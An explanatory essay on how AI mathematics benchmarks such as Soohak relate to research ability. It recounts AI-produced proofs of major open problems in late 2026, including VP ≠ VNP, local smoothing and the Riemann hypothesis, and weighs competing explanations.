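Tests with short answers and a time limit can reward contest skill even when researchers write the questions. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SOOHAK*, found this when they tested people on their benchmark. Soohak's main part has 340 advanced problems, many close to current research. Gemini 3 Pro solved 30.4 percent and GPT-5 26.4 percent.

For the comparison, five teams of five people had four and a half hours for 79 problems, 30 of which came from the advanced part. They could search the web and use algebra software, but not AI. One team consisted of researchers with PhDs in mathematics and computer science. The others were mostly students, many of whom had won olympiad medals.

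A team of mathematics students with olympiad experience scored highest, and the researchers scored below the top student teams. Son and colleagues call this a "task-format mismatch". The time limit favoured people who could spot a short route to an answer, and the range of topics gave specialists little chance to use what they knew best. Despite their lower scores, the researchers would probably prove more new theorems over the next five years than the winning students.

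A single team of five can't represent researchers in general, and conditions varied between sessions. But the result is also a reason for caution about the models' scores. Gemini 3 Pro solved 60.8 percent of the 79 problems and the human teams solved 50.6 percent between them, which does not show that the model was a better mathematician than all 25 people together.

Soohak also includes 99 flawed problems, which contain a contradiction, lack a necessary assumption or have no unique answer. A model passes only if it points out the flaw. The highest score was 49.5 percent, and the models that did best on the ordinary problems scored lower. Researchers often need to check for such flaws first, but contest training gives little practice in this because organisers remove faulty questions.

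### The open problems of autumn 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 open problems, according to the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's *Open No More* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes them to an internal frontier model. Six months earlier, the Riemann-Bench paper had described research-level mathematics as beyond the models of the time. More results from OpenAI and Anthropic followed within weeks of the October release.

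| Date in 2026 | Problem | Result | Proof from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October | Unique games conjecture, about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions | Proved | OpenAI |
| 6 October | Colours needed for the plane | At least 6, up from 5 | OpenAI |
| 26 October | Local smoothing conjecture, about waves | Proved | OpenAI |
| 26 October | Exponential time hypothesis, about the time needed for certain logic problems | Refuted | OpenAI, then Anthropic |
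| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis, which governs how prime numbers are spread out | Proved | Levent Alpöge, using Anthropic models |
| 23 November | VP ≠ VNP, about the cost of a calculation | Proved | Anthropic, then OpenAI |
| 24 November | Exponent of matrix multiplication | Exactly 9/4 | OpenAI |

The plane problem is to find the fewest colours needed to colour every point of the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart match. In 2018, Aubrey de Grey used an arrangement of 1,581 points to show that four colours are not enough. In *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, William Gasarch (2026) assumed at first that OpenAI's model had found a larger arrangement by clever searching.

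The model instead proved that if five colours were enough, a five-colouring with certain regularity properties would also have to exist, and then that no such colouring exists. Mathematicians had studied regular colourings but had not found a way to use them to rule out irregular ones. This proof is hard to reconcile with the idea that the models only recognise contest tricks.

Specialists were as badly prepared as people who had read the benchmark results. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, writes that in January 2026 he expected the unique games conjecture to take another 10 to 20 years. The night before the Riemann news, a dinner companion asked the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, whether a solution was still several years away. The proof about matrix multiplication came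 four days later. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, writes that he had not expected it to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in computer science.

### VP ≠ VNP

The conjecture VP ≠ VNP concerns two calculations that look almost the same, the determinant and the permanent. For a two-by-two grid of numbers with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger grids, the permanent adds up every product that takes one number from each row and each column, and the determinant does the same but gives half of the products a minus sign.

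A 20-by-20 grid has about 2.4 × 10^18 such products. One can find the determinant without working them all out by subtracting multiples of one row from another until most of the grid is zero, which takes a few thousand steps and leaves the determinant unchanged. These subtractions do change the permanent, and the fastest known methods for calculating it take about 2^n steps for an n-by-n grid.

In the late 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that no shortcut of this kind exists for the permanent. More precisely, he conjectured that the number of additions and multiplications it requires grows faster than any fixed power of n. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a blog post by Fortnow, gives the bound that Anthropic's model proved. For large n, the number of operations is at least

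2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) = n^(c(log n)^(1/3))

where c is a positive constant and the logarithm is to base 2. The right-hand side is a power of n whose exponent keeps growing, so it eventually overtakes n², n¹⁰⁰ and every other fixed power. It grows very slowly. If c were 1, the exponent would be 2 for a grid with 256 rows and 4 for one with 2^64 rows. The true cost may be far higher, since the bound is still nowhere near 2^n.

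OpenAI released its own proof later the same day, with a slightly weaker bound. According to *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026), both proofs seem to compress the calculation in some way and then finish with diagonalization. This nineteenth-century method shows that a list is incomplete by constructing something that differs from each entry in at least one place.

People had supplied the question, the definitions and many of the methods. Valiant had proved that the permanent is among the hardest problems of its type, so determining how much computation it requires would settle the whole conjecture. Anthropic's proof also uses a variant of a theory developed by Volker Strassen, but it uses almost none of the algebraic geometry that other mathematicians had spent years developing for this question.

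Both proofs come with Lean versions, which Aaronson considers a stricter check than a journal would normally require. Lean confirms that each step follows from the ones before. People still have to check that the formal statement is the intended theorem, as Gasarch points out, but that means reading definitions instead of the whole argument.

### The local smoothing conjecture

When many ripples on a pond reach the same point together, they can briefly make a high peak. In 1991 Christopher Sogge conjectured that such strong focusing can't last, so that waves are much less concentrated at a typical moment than at the worst moment. The conjecture is important partly because it implies others, including the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how small a region can be if it contains a needle pointing in every direction.

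The journalist 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* that OpenAI's model proved local smoothing in every dimension, and with it the Kakeya conjecture. Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang had proved local smoothing in two dimensions in 2019, and Wang and Joshua Zahl had proved the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions in 2025. The model's key step was to construct a new auxiliary equation. OpenAI had the proof on 18 October 2026 and a Lean version the next day.

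The company then asked outside experts how to publish it, and they advised releasing the model's own text straight away. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls such manuscripts "raw research data". OpenAI wants mathematicians to act as "shepherds" who organise groups to study a result and explain it to others.

Human researchers have plenty to do. Gasarch writes that even experts found most of the October papers hard to read. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali wrote simpler proofs soon after OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Three researchers agreed to lead the study of that result, including Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis in 1999.

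Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song divided the work similarly for their November paper on finding the cheapest way to connect a network. They say the main ideas came entirely from GPT-6.2 Astra and that they checked, simplified and clarified the argument. None of the benchmarks in this section gives credit for a proof that other people can understand and build on.

### What contest scores had to do with it

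If contest scores predict research ability, research results should follow a rise in contest scores, and the models with the best scores should produce those results first. Across the field as a whole, near-perfect AIME scores and an IMO gold came in 2025, and solutions to famous open problems followed in 2026. But almost everything about language models improved over those years, so this sequence is weak evidence of a connection.

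The prediction about individual models has less support. Scores on a saturated test can't show which leading model will prove a theorem first. In April 2026, scores on such a test couldn't even distinguish models about to be useful in research from models years away from that.

Another explanation is that new training methods and much more computing produced the research ability. In that case, models with equal contest scores could differ widely in research, and the same model should improve when it has longer to think. Good evidence supports the second prediction. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 30.3 percent of TCS-Bench, while its slower Deep Think version solved 52 percent. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b solved 18.5 percent of Soohak's advanced problems within three tries, and 29.7 percent when it reasoned harder and had five times the space to do so.

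It is less clear how much computing the open problems required. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reported OpenAI's statement that most of October's results came from a single prompt to a single agent. That suggests mathematicians weren't steering the work step by step, but one agent can run for a very long time. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17.4 million lines of Lean.

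These two explanations are compatible. Reinforcement learning on contest problems probably helped train the systems that later solved open problems. Contests would then have contributed to the research ability, even though the scores did not predict well when that ability would appear. To separate the effects, someone could give an older model with near-perfect contest scores the same open problems and the same computing as a newer one. If the older model solved almost none, the newer model's advantage would come from its training.

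A more sceptical explanation is that companies publish their successes, which reveal little about how often the models fail. If so, the success rate should be low on any list of problems drawn up in advance. October's release allows a rare check, because OpenAI said its model had attempted about 4,000 research problems, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026). The model solved 372 of them, or about 9 percent.

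The prediction was right, and anyone who inferred from the headlines that AI could now solve any problem they gave it would have been wrong about nine times in ten. A 9 percent success rate would be low on an exam, but mathematicians had left these questions unsolved, and a person who settled even a few of the best-known ones would be famous. The sceptical explanation is a good reason to ask how many problems a model attempted, but not to dismiss the proofs.

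The rate would also differ for another list of problems. A mathematician's own minor questions may be easier than OpenAI's 4,000, and the most famous conjectures are presumably harder. Fortnow noted in October that none of the new results brought anyone closer to settling P versus NP, and he was no more hopeful after VP ≠ VNP. The VP ≠ VNP proof covers only calculations built from addition and multiplication, while ordinary computer programs can reach answers in other ways.

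In 2022 Fortnow thought AI was a long way from checking the details of his proofs, and in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) he admits he failed to imagine that it would soon be finding proofs itself. He has given up predicting what AI will prove next, except that in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), published on 3 December, he tells readers not to expect it to settle P versus NP soon.
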